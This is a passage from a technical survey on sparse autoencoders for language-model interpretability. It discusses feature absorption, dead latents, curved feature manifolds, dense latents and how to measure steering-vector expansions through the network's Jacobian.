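Changing the dictionary's size can also change what counts as a single unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first. It split an atom for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Geometry alone can't show whether the network adds up these parts to represent Einstein or has a separate direction for Einstein that merely lies near theirs. In the first case, the one-atom expansion in the first dictionary leaves out these parts, while in the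 second, the longer expansion is misleading.

### The wrong sparsity and dead latents

Some of this instability may come from allowing too few active latents. Suppose two perpendicular features, d₁ and d₂, each fire alone a quarter of the time and together half the time, always at strength 1. An SAE with two latents and K = 2 can learn d₁ and d₂ and make no error. With K = 1, that same pair leaves a mean squared error of 0.5, because one feature is missing whenever both are active. Replacing d₂ with the halfway direction h = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 cuts the error to 0.125. A steering vector along d₂ then has the expansion

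d₂ = √2 h − d₁

This looks like a contrast between two things, although it is a single feature.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an incorrect sparsity level makes SAEs mix correlated features in this way. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this mixing in their SAEs. A latent for words beginning with "a" was easy to find in the smallest dictionaries, hard in medium ones and easy again in the largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the latent was no longer harder to find in the medium ones. Atoms for different beginnings with "a", such as "ap" and "ad", were also less alike in a larger dictionary, with a median cosine of 0.144 at 32,768 atoms and 0.008 at 131,072. But the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents, so its size may not explain the difference.

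Raising K isn't a complete solution, because Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the share of latents that two runs had in common. One possible reason is that the extra latents represent weaker features, which the data determine less well.

Coherence in the true dictionary can make training fail. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) generated 256-dimensional data from 1,024 atoms with 16 active at a time. With unrelated atoms, every SAE design they tried worked reasonably well, and few latents died. When they gave the atoms a large shared component, so that a typical pair had a cosine of about 0.9, 97.7% of the latents died in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents, and it explained only 47% of the variance. In their own design, which combines a squared penalty with an ℓ₁ penalty adjusted for each latent, 41% of the latents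 died, and it explained 51% of the variance.

A cosine of 0.9 between typical atoms is far higher than anyone has measured in a trained dictionary, so this is an extreme test. On real activations, TopK SAEs with 32 active latents lost 14% of their latents on Pythia-70M and 88% on Llama 3.1 8B. Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately left out the usual methods for reviving dead latents, and the Llama run used only about 400 million tokens, so a normal training run should lose fewer. Their design kept more latents alive on Llama but explained only 20% of the variance, against 51% for TopK.

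A dead latent's atom is still in the decoder, so a solver could select it even though training never gave it a meaning. Researchers should remove these atoms before expanding a direction. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms with 88% of its latents dead has fewer than 16,000 atoms that describe the data. The TopK dictionaries for Llama also contained pairs of atoms with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. A code that uses one atom from a duplicate pair can't be unique, because the other atom could replace it.

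### When the atom is missing

A fixed number of latents puts rare features at a disadvantage. Consider one spare latent in Dorrell's loss, with λ = 0.1. A feature that fires at strength 1 with probability p, perpendicular to all existing atoms, adds p to the loss while it is missing. Assigning the latent to it reduces the loss by

p(1 − λ)² = 0.81p

Alternatively, the latent could represent a combination of two perpendicular features that already have atoms. If they fire together at strength 1 with probability q, this reduces the loss by about 0.11q. Representing the combination therefore reduces the loss more than representing the rare feature if the combination occurs more than about eight times as often. Adding combinations to a TopK SAE has no such benefit unless K is too small, but representing a common feature still reduces the loss more than representing an equally strong rare one.

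Rare features also have few training examples. A feature that fires on one token in ten million occurs about 800 times in the eight billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used, and about 40 times in Chaudhry and colleagues' Llama run.

A feature can matter to the network's behaviour even if it rarely appears in the SAE's training data. For example, a model might use one direction to decide whether to refuse a request, while an SAE trained on web text almost never encounters harmful instructions. If the dictionary has no atom for that direction and no related atoms, a solver will fit it no better than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, fifty atoms from a dictionary of 16,384 would then capture at most about 32% of its squared length. Related atoms may improve the fit, but the expansion will be long and its atoms will describe the feature only indirectly. The refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B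 Chat behaved much like this in Kissane and colleagues' web-text SAE.

A dense expansion can therefore mean that the direction combines many features or that the dictionary lacks one. It can also come from sampling noise. To help rule that out, we can split the prompts into two random halves, compute a steering vector from each, expand both vectors and compare the remainders, meaning the parts that the expansions miss. The remainders should be nearly unrelated if they are noise and similar if the dictionary lacks a feature. Many small, systematic differences between the prompts would also make them similar.

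Researchers can separate those two cases by training another dictionary on text where the behaviour is common, without using the steering vector. A single atom close to the vector would be good evidence that the network has one feature in that direction, particularly if independent runs find the same atom.

Pooling the dictionaries from several existing runs takes less compute, and it helps because each contains features that the others miss. By the earlier counting argument, fifty atoms from a pool of nine 16,384-atom dictionaries (147,456 atoms) can capture at most 0.38 of a random direction's squared length, only slightly more than the 0.32 for a single dictionary. The pool also contains many near-duplicates, so long expansions in it will be ambiguous. A single close match is easier to interpret because it is unlikely to arise by chance, since the best cosine between a random direction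 and 147,456 random atoms is only about 0.1.

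## Features that are correlated, curved or dense

The theorems about training mostly assume that features fire independently, that each has one fixed direction, and that only a few are active at a time. Language models seem to violate all three assumptions. Some features occur only when another does, the values of some concepts lie along a curve, and some directions are active on nearly every token. Each violation changes how many atoms are needed to write a causal direction, and better training would fix only some of the resulting problems.

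### General features that dissolve into specific ones

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a unit vector p and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector q. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is p + q. In this simplified picture, other words that start with S have the activation p. With p and q as atoms, the code for "short" has two entries of 1. But suppose we replace q with

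a = (p + q)/√2

Now the code for "short" has a single entry of √2, and the codes for the other words still use p. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the second gives sparser codes whether we count atoms or add up coefficients. A sparsity objective therefore favours the second, even though its latent for "starts with S" stays off for "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature fired only alongside another.

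The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. The atom of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off latents one at a time while the model named the word's first letter. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, and this effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from its atom. Someone searching the dictionary for "starts with S" would probably ignore an atom with a cosine of 0.12, even though this one carries the causal information for "short".

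Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, had some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs had more. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates.

In the two-feature example, p keeps its own atom, so the general direction still has a one-atom expansion. The specific direction is the one that gets longer:

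q = √2 a − p

As in the earlier example with K = 1, a single feature now looks like a contrast. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the pattern of inputs it fires on, and finds that neither implies the other in general. Here the SAE has recovered the direction of "starts with S" but not its firing pattern.

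The general direction loses its atom when every input that contains it also contains a specific feature with an atom of its own. Every word that starts with S is, after all, some particular word. Let the specific features be perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with atoms (p + qᵢ)/√2. An atom for p would then never be needed. To write p, we have to add up many of the specific atoms so that their shared part accumulates while the rest averages out. The best combination of k of them captures a share of p's squared length equal to

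k/(k + 1)

One atom captures half of the direction's squared norm, nine capture 90%, and 99 bring the relative error down to 0.1. If the dictionary contains a thousand such atoms, any 99 of them work equally well, so the expansion is long and far from unique. A long list of atoms with related meanings and similar positive coefficients would be a warning sign in practice. The average of those atoms may describe the direction better than any selection from them.

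### Why more data or a wider dictionary doesn't prevent this

In Dorrell's earlier example, the features for dogs and Labradors merge because the Labrador feature is always off when the dog feature is off. Correlation alone doesn't make features merge. Features for categories such as "mammal" and "fish" stay separate, whatever the angle between their directions, if at least half of all tokens involve no animal.

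Dorrell uses the same result to explain why larger SAEs often split a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) into separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. So the split isn't evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* traces merging, splitting, absorption and differences between random seeds to the training objective. These problems would therefore occur even with unlimited data and no limits from the encoder or optimiser. In the paper's model, features are rays with non-negative strengths, and merging and splitting are fixed properties of the objective. Absorption and differences between seeds arise in sequence, as the latents that training selects first change what remains for the others to reconstruct.

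Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as more of the general feature moves into the specific atom. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the proof only compares solutions within one family, whose atoms don't have unit length, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. The atoms in the example above do have unit length, and absorption still cuts the sum of coefficients for "short" from 2 to 1.41.

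According to the survey, an SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features, which researchers call hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term and gets worse as the dictionary narrows, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts that general features return in sufficiently large SAEs, but the Gemma SAEs with about 65,000 latents had higher absorption rates than those with 16,000.

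### Features that curve

The linear representation hypothesis treats each feature as a ray, one direction scaled by a strength. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as the sum of a few points, where each concept contributes a point from its own manifold, which can be a curve or curved surface. If every manifold is a ray, their model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

They looked for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by varying one quantity at a time in a fixed sentence. The days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, temperatures roughly a line, and colours a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved activations along these shapes, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. The shapes are therefore causal, at least for these prompts.

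Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing a manifold if one fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a tolerance. The group can have at most k atoms, where k is the dimension of the flat space containing the manifold (two for a circle, three for a helix). Their theorem, described earlier, guarantees capture when k atoms span that space and μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The proof directly applies sparse recovery. Since the k atoms span the flat space, every point on the manifold has a code that uses only them. Low coherence ensures that an ideal sparse solver puts almost all its weight on these atoms. If the reconstruction error is at most λ, the weight on all other atoms is also of order λ, so dropping them has little effect. The proof needs an ideal solver because a trained encoder may return one of the many other codes for the same points.

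An ordinary SAE can't represent a circle centred on the origin in the way the theorem describes. Its coefficients are non-negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Covering the whole circle takes at least three atoms in the plane. Among any three, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 1/3 for k = 2.

When the SAE has more atoms than it needs for a manifold, different atoms can specialise in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, each region has its own atom, and these atoms rarely fire together. In dilution, several overlapping atoms fire at every point, but no small group covers the whole manifold. To tell the forms apart, they fit an Ising model, which estimates whether two atoms tend to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for the other atoms. These couplings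 are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution.

Their synthetic benchmark has 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each activation is the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents. To measure how well an SAE captured each manifold, they selected atoms greedily, kept the SAE's coefficients for those atoms, and calculated how much of the manifold's variance the resulting reconstruction explained.

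Sparse autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of atoms, and with many more, they became diluted. The Ising couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents. That range fits the geometry better, because four manifolds in this benchmark together occupy about ten dimensions on average.

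SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, were trained on Llama, and those that explained more than 85% of the variance were analysed. None captured the manifolds compactly. As atoms were added to the group used to represent a manifold, the variance explained kept rising until the group was far larger than the manifold's dimension, which suggests dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents fired at every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others tracked the decade. Atoms matched poorly between SAEs, but the codes that different SAEs gave to points on the same manifold agreed well. Some of the instability between training runs may therefore come from there being several equally good ways to tile the same curve.

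Despite these results, a causal direction in the manifold's space may still need only a few atoms. Suppose an SAE has seven atoms in a plane, one pointing at each day of the week, and exactly one fires for each day. Any two of the atoms span the plane, so every direction in it has an exact two-atom expansion. But the capture test keeps the encoder's coefficients, so two atoms would reconstruct only two of the seven days, or 29% of the variance. The expansion in this example is sparse but not unique, since any of the 21 pairs of atoms would give one. The test doesn't show how many atoms a solver would need for Llama's manifolds.

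### Why a circle has no steering vector

Even a perfect expansion of a direction through a curve can be misleading, because the direction depends on where we start. Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is

v = (−0.38, 0.78)

Adding v to Monday gives Tuesday. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding v moves it to (−1.28, 1.22). This point is 1.76 from the centre, well off the circle, and its angle lies between Wednesday and Thursday. So v shifts Monday one day later, but its effect on Thursday is closer to a slight shift earlier and a much stronger activation. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often brittle because it pushes activations off the manifold in this way.

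Averaging over more prompts makes things worse. The seven vectors that lead from each day to the next add up to zero, because together they go once around the circle. A difference of means for "one day later", computed from all seven days, would therefore be only noise, and a solver would then expand that noise in the dictionary. The network still has a causal variable, but it is a position in a plane, and moving to the next day is a rotation.

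The plane is therefore the right object to expand, using the earlier definition of a shared support for a subspace. Distributed alignment search can find such a subspace because it swaps positions between inputs instead of adding a fixed vector. Temperature is easier because its manifold is close to a line, so a single direction may work over most of the range.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many atoms a multi-dimensional feature needs when only a few can be active at once. Let the feature fill part of an n-dimensional space in every direction, let k atoms be active at a time, and let ε be the relative error we allow. If k is below n, the dictionary needs at least

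C · (1/ε)^((n − k)/k)

atoms for this one feature, where C depends on n, k and how much of the space the feature fills. With one active atom and ε = 0.1, covering a whole plane takes 16 atoms, and every extra dimension multiplies the power in the formula by ten. The number of atoms thus grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. But once k reaches n, the growth stops completely, and n atoms reconstruct the feature exactly.

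An SAE with 50 active latents can easily use two of them to represent a circle. The bound matters when many features share the active latents. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic tests, halving the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of atoms carrying most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 647. For four-dimensional features, the number of atoms stayed near eight.

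An ℓ₁ penalty encourages feature splitting even when k is large enough. The penalty shrinks every coefficient, leaving an error of λ along each active axis. A new atom at equal angles to n perpendicular active axes has an inner product of λ√n with this error. For n > 1, this exceeds λ, the penalty per unit of the atom's coefficient, so using the atom lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a small enough penalty, adding any other direction from the feature's space to its basis lowers the loss. Their proof assumes optimal codes and an ℓ₁ penalty, so it doesn't cover TopK.

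SASA is an SAE whose units are blocks of atoms. The encoder scores each block by the length of its coefficient vector, keeps the highest-scoring blocks and sets the rest to zero. Inside an active block, the coefficients can take any values, including negative ones. A further penalty favors blocks that use only as many dimensions as they need. For a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution provably puts the whole feature in one block.

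On GPT-2 small, they compared 4,096 blocks of six atoms, 20 of them active, with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of atoms and active coefficients:

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% at best |
| Average absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% at best |
| Predicting which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
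| Prediction quality with reconstructed activations | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The concept families include weekdays, months and countries. Blocks reduced absorption a lot but reconstructed slightly worse. They were also harder to describe in a sentence, as expected when a single block contains all the months.

One block for months in Mistral 7B also had a causal effect. Removing its subspace from the activation cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing comparison subspaces left it at 84.7% or more. A month name was still fairly likely after the block's subspace was removed, so the block doesn't contain everything the model uses to predict one.

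The natural count for a causal direction is then the number of blocks needed to write it. Rotating the atoms within a block doesn't change this count, and near-duplicates inside a block no longer make the answer ambiguous. Under a version of the coherence theorem that counts blocks instead of atoms, uniqueness depends on the cosines between vectors in *different* blocks. Blocks fit arbitrary vectors more easily than single atoms do. By the earlier counting argument, 20 of these blocks can capture up to about 54% of a random direction's squared length in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 41% for 20 single atoms from a dictionary of the same size. A single block can capture only about 4%, so a close fit from one block is still strong evidence.

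### Latents that are almost always on

Sparse recovery also assumes that each feature is usually absent, but many SAEs have latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these dense latents are artefacts of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents arise from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Something in the activations must therefore produce them.

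Most of the densest latents come in nearly opposite pairs, one for each side of a line. If a causal direction lies along that line, either atom can represent it by itself, given a coefficient of the right sign, so density alone doesn't make an expansion long.

Some of these lines have identifiable functions. Latents 13748 and 14325 are a pair whose activity closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing their direction changes that uncertainty, and freezing the model's final normalisation step shrinks the effect. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through the normalisation. Other dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, or promote words with a particular first letter.

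A third group has no known fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and used a language model to judge which side the output matched. The judgment was inconclusive in 2 to 5% of cases when the judge's examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. A steering vector along one of these lines would have a perfect one-atom expansion but no explanation that applies outside the prompts it came from.

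### A dense component with no useful atoms

A direction that spreads across many dense dimensions at once is a harder case. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear channel alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The channel can pass 24 dimensions of the activation with no sparsity limit, and the SAE reconstructs the rest. This cut the number of dense latents by up to 84% and made the SAE better for detecting concepts and making targeted edits.

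Removing the 24-dimensional component multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance multiplied it by only 2.8, even though they span nearly the same space, so a small change in which directions are removed can greatly change the loss. An ordinary sparse dictionary spreads the component over very many latents. Switching off the 787 latents most aligned with it multiplied the loss by only 2.9.

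Twenty-four atoms could in principle span such a component exactly, and 24 counts as few here, but the component has no obvious preferred axes. If the dictionary contained 24 perpendicular atoms for it, the best five would capture only about 65% of a typical direction's squared length, and rotating the atoms would give a completely different code. The expansion would list coordinates without explaining anything. If the dictionary has no atoms for the component because a separate channel handles it, there is no short expansion.

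A steering vector contains only the part of the dense component that differs between the two sets of prompts, but that part may be large. Deng and colleagues found that removing the dense component reduced the accuracy of identifying an exam question's topic from 98.7% to chance, so prompt sets about different topics probably differ in that component. If half of a steering vector's squared length is in the dense component and the sparse atoms don't cover that half, no sparse expansion can have a relative error below 0.71.

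SAE errors can contain the same kind of structure. If the linear part of the error, described earlier, maps v to v/2, the difference of mean codes reconstructs only half of v, however many latents we keep.

Some of this predictable error comes from the choice of training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) attribute it to training SAEs on broad text, so that their limited number of latents captures only common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on only clinical questions and answers, and these explained up to 20% more of the variance. This supports the earlier advice to try a specialised dictionary before concluding that a direction is dense.

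### What better training can fix

These problems may come from how SAEs have been trained so far rather than from sparse description itself, and there is decent evidence for this. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and requires each smaller one to reconstruct the activations on its own. The small dictionaries therefore have to keep the general features, which reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to objectives that make each activation's code sparse in isolation. It adds a penalty that encourages consistent choices of latents across a batch, and reports much less of both problems with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy of features into the dictionary.

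The improvements so far are partial. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison, a Matryoshka SAE averaged 46.4% absorption on the concept families, against 52.7% for TopK. In *Broken Latents*, a forum post, an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights eliminated absorption in a toy model, but SAEs of this kind still showed problematic patterns on Gemma 2 2B.

These methods change the objective. A better optimiser for the old objective could increase absorption, since the absorbed dictionary can be the sparser one, as in the example of "short". *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), which reports 3,300 training runs on synthetic data, considers what follows if trained SAEs don't reach the optimum where theory predicts merging. In that case, imperfect training may be preserving some general features.

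So the reply is strongest for hierarchies, where the network may well have a separate direction for each feature and a different objective could find them. For curves, it holds only if the description can use subspaces as its units, because no choice of single atoms makes "one day later" a fixed direction. It is weakest for the dense component, where the best results came from exempting part of the activation from sparsity. With a dictionary that has such a dense part, a researcher can first project the steering vector onto that part, report how much of its squared length lies there, and then try to write only the remainder as a combination of a few atoms.

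## From geometric fit to causal effect

An expansion Dc can make ‖v − Dc‖ small and still differ from v in its effect on the network's output. Adding a small vector e to an activation changes the output by approximately Je, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers, whose entries give the change in each output per unit change in each activation coordinate. So when an expansion misses a part e of the direction, Je matters more than the length of e.

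### A close fit with the wrong effect

Suppose a network has two activation coordinates and two outputs. One unit of the first coordinate raises the first output by 0.1, and one unit of the second raises the second output by 2. The steering vector v = (3, 1) then changes the outputs by Jv = (0.3, 2). The dictionary contains the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and we may use only one of them:

| Expansion | Cosine with v | Effect on the outputs | Relative error of the effect |
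|---|---|---|---|
| 3d₁ | 0.95 | (0.3, 0) | 0.99 |
| d₂ | 0.32 | (0, 2) | 0.15 |

Any standard solver would pick d₁, but steering with 3d₁ would barely change the output, because most of v's length lies along a coordinate that has little effect on it.

This J stretches some directions 20 times as much as others, so a relative error of ε in the expansion can cause a relative error of up to 20ε in the effect. To guarantee an effect within 20% of the target, we would need a relative error of at most 0.01 in the expansion, which means a cosine of at least 0.99995.

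### Replacing D with JD

We can instead measure the error through J from the start. The problem is then to find a code c with at most k non-zero entries such that

‖J(v − Dc)‖ ≤ ε‖Jv‖

This is the original problem with Jv as the target and JD as the dictionary. Sparse recovery theory still applies, but its conditions now concern JD with its columns rescaled to unit length. Coherence, for example, becomes the largest absolute cosine between the effects of two different atoms.

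That can be far from the coherence of D. Unit atoms along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are near-duplicates in activation space, with a cosine of 0.98. Under the J above, their effects point along (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2), which have a cosine of −0.6. Conversely, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the output depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, their effects are identical and no steering experiment could distinguish them. J therefore lowers the pair's restricted isometry constant δ₂ from 0.98 to 0.6 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 1 in the second.

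An invertible J would leave the exact codes unchanged, as the changes of inner product discussed earlier do. In transformers, J may be far from invertible. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on choosing steering directions by their effect on the output, describes the resulting measure of distance as rank-deficient and ill-conditioned. Suppose that Gemma 2 2B's later layers respond equally to 500 of the 2,304 dimensions and not at all to the rest. Any 501 columns of JD are then linearly dependent, so exact codes can be unique only up to 250 atoms, compared with 1,152 for a random D.

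A good fit also becomes easier to get by chance. The fifty-atom ceiling calculated earlier rises from 0.32 with 2,304 dimensions to 0.84 with 500. Measuring error through J therefore makes a short expansion more likely to exist and less likely to be unique. Random control vectors should go through J as well.

A good Euclidean fit would be enough if J nearly preserved the relevant lengths. Krahmer, Needell and Ward (2015), in *Compressive Sensing with Redundant Dictionaries and Structured Measurements*, study such a condition, called D-RIP, under which a matrix nearly preserves the length of every vector that is a sum of a few atoms. Suppose a rescaled J satisfies D-RIP for sums of up to 2k atoms, with a constant of 0.1, and v is a sum of k atoms. Then the relative error of a k-atom approximation to v, measured after applying J, is at most √(1.1/0.9), or about 1.11, times its Euclidean relative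 error.

Many kinds of random matrix satisfy D-RIP, and *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* bounds how much multiplying a dictionary by a random matrix can worsen its restricted isometry constant. But J comes from training, which gives no reason to expect it to preserve the lengths of all sparse sums equally well.

Cui and colleagues propose a similar change of geometry as a training method. They weight the reconstruction error by a matrix Γ, which replaces the features' inner products, DᵀD, with DᵀΓᵀΓD. They argue that an SAE recovers features better when this product is closer to the identity matrix. A researcher can choose Γ to separate the features, whereas the network determines J.

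### Choosing a measure of effect

Equal changes in logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, can have very different effects on what the model writes, which is a drawback of using logits as the outputs. For example, raising the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million hardly changes the text.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, accounts for this by measuring the change in the whole next-token distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a small change e it is approximately

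½ eᵀMe, with M = JᵀHJ

Here J maps a change in the activation to a change in the model's final hidden state. H is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Picozzi compared this prediction with the measured divergence in 99 cases across 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

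To use M in the sparse problem, we write it as AᵀA and use AD as the dictionary. M differs from prompt to prompt, but we can average it over many prompts, and the best code for the averaged matrix minimises the average predicted divergence. Picozzi found that changes computed with such an average carried over to new prompts and disturbed the model's behaviour on reference prompts less than changes computed with Euclidean distance.

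According to *FishBack*, computing all of M for an 8-billion-parameter model takes thousands of Jacobian products per steering step. An iterative solver such as ISTA avoids this because each update requires only DᵀM(v − Dc), which takes one product with J and one with its transpose per prompt.

Because J maps some directions to zero, a solver could leave large errors in those directions without penalty. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a metric that adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction has some weight. This is a sensible precaution because a direction with no first-order effect may still have an effect when the push is large.

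*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) gives an example of how badly the linear approximation can fail. Let the output be z + Kz³, and move z from 0 to −1. The approximation predicts a change of −1, but the true change is −1 − K, which is −11 when K is 10. Checking the curvature at the starting point wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second derivative there is zero. Steering vectors are often large enough for such errors to matter, so even when the fit through J is good, researchers still need to add v and Dc to the model separately and compare the outputs.

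### When two latents have the same effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define three ways in which two latents can be similar. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their atoms. Activation similarity measures how consistently they fire together:

E[cⱼcₖ] / √(E[cⱼ²] E[cₖ²])

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when each latent is switched off, across many inputs. If J is the same for every input and the linear approximation holds, then

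causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Two latents can therefore have identical atoms and a causal similarity of zero if they never fire on the same input. This happens when an SAE splits one feature between latents that cover different contexts. Two latents with nearly parallel atoms can also have opposite effects. For the earlier pair, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the cosine between their effects is −1 if J maps the first coordinate to zero.

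Only the second factor matters for expanding a causal direction. The researcher sets the coefficients, so it makes no difference whether the latents would have fired together. Causal similarity as defined here could therefore rule out a good substitute for an atom. It is better suited to testing whether two latents play the same role when the network processes ordinary text. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs by activation similarity alone, so their experiments don't show how often similarity between atoms fails to match similarity between their effects in real dictionaries.

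Cosines also poorly predict how latents in different layers influence one another. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two earlier latents can each have a low cosine with a later latent yet jointly activate it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a linear probe to read truth from its activations. They ranked 16,384 latents by the inner product of their atoms with the probe, and again by how strongly each latent's coefficient affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The second ranking is by the size of Jd when that preference is the only output. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about 0.6.

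Removing 16 latents that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and effect changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 chosen for alignment but not for effect changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. This comparison favours the first group because its selection used the model's gradients. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller. Removing the first group changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the second changed 8.5%.

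A fairer comparison used only the probe and the latents' activations. Choosing 16 latents by how much they contributed to the probe's reading changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as choosing by alignment alone. Part of the problem with alignment is therefore that it selects latents that rarely fire or fire weakly. A probe is also a reading direction, so there was little reason to expect the atoms closest to it to write the answer.

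### Atoms that match a feature but never fire for it

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy model with known features to test what a close match between a feature and an atom implies. The model compresses 32 synthetic features into eight dimensions and then reconstructs them, with each feature absent 95% of the time. During training, it dropped the ten least important features and kept the other 22. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the model's activations, including a good one with four active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13.

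For each of the 22 features, Bal found the atom with the largest absolute cosine and then presented the feature alone 500 times. If the atom's latent never fired, switching it off could not change the output, so Bal called the match causally inert.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of the features matched with a cosine of at least 0.90 were inert in the poor SAE, and 9% in the good one. The 77% is misleading because it is 17 of all 22 features, whatever their cosine, and the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having met the 0.90 threshold. Bal later retrained both SAEs and counted only the matches above 0.90. Of these, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE (17%) and 2 of 22 in the good one (9%). The poor SAE also varied a great deal between versions, since only about 11% of features met the threshold in the original runs.

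Even the lower rates are striking, because the two inert matches in the good SAE were almost perfect, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In one case, the toy model had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single atom for that line. The SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so the latent fires for feature 1 and never for feature 8. The other inert match in the good SAE and all three in the poor one have the same explanation.

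The encoder fails here, but the atom works well as a direction. When Bal added a negative multiple of the atom to the activations, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. This ratio ranged from 143 to 310 across the five inert matches. An expansion of a causal direction can have negative coefficients, so it could use this atom to represent feature 8.

The expansion would still be easy to misread. Researchers usually describe a latent by the inputs that make it fire, and the latent here fires on inputs that contain feature 1. A coefficient of −2 would therefore look like a reduction in feature 1, although adding the vector to an activation without feature 1 produces feature 8. Mayne and colleagues raised the same ambiguity for the nearly opposite pair in Gemma 2.

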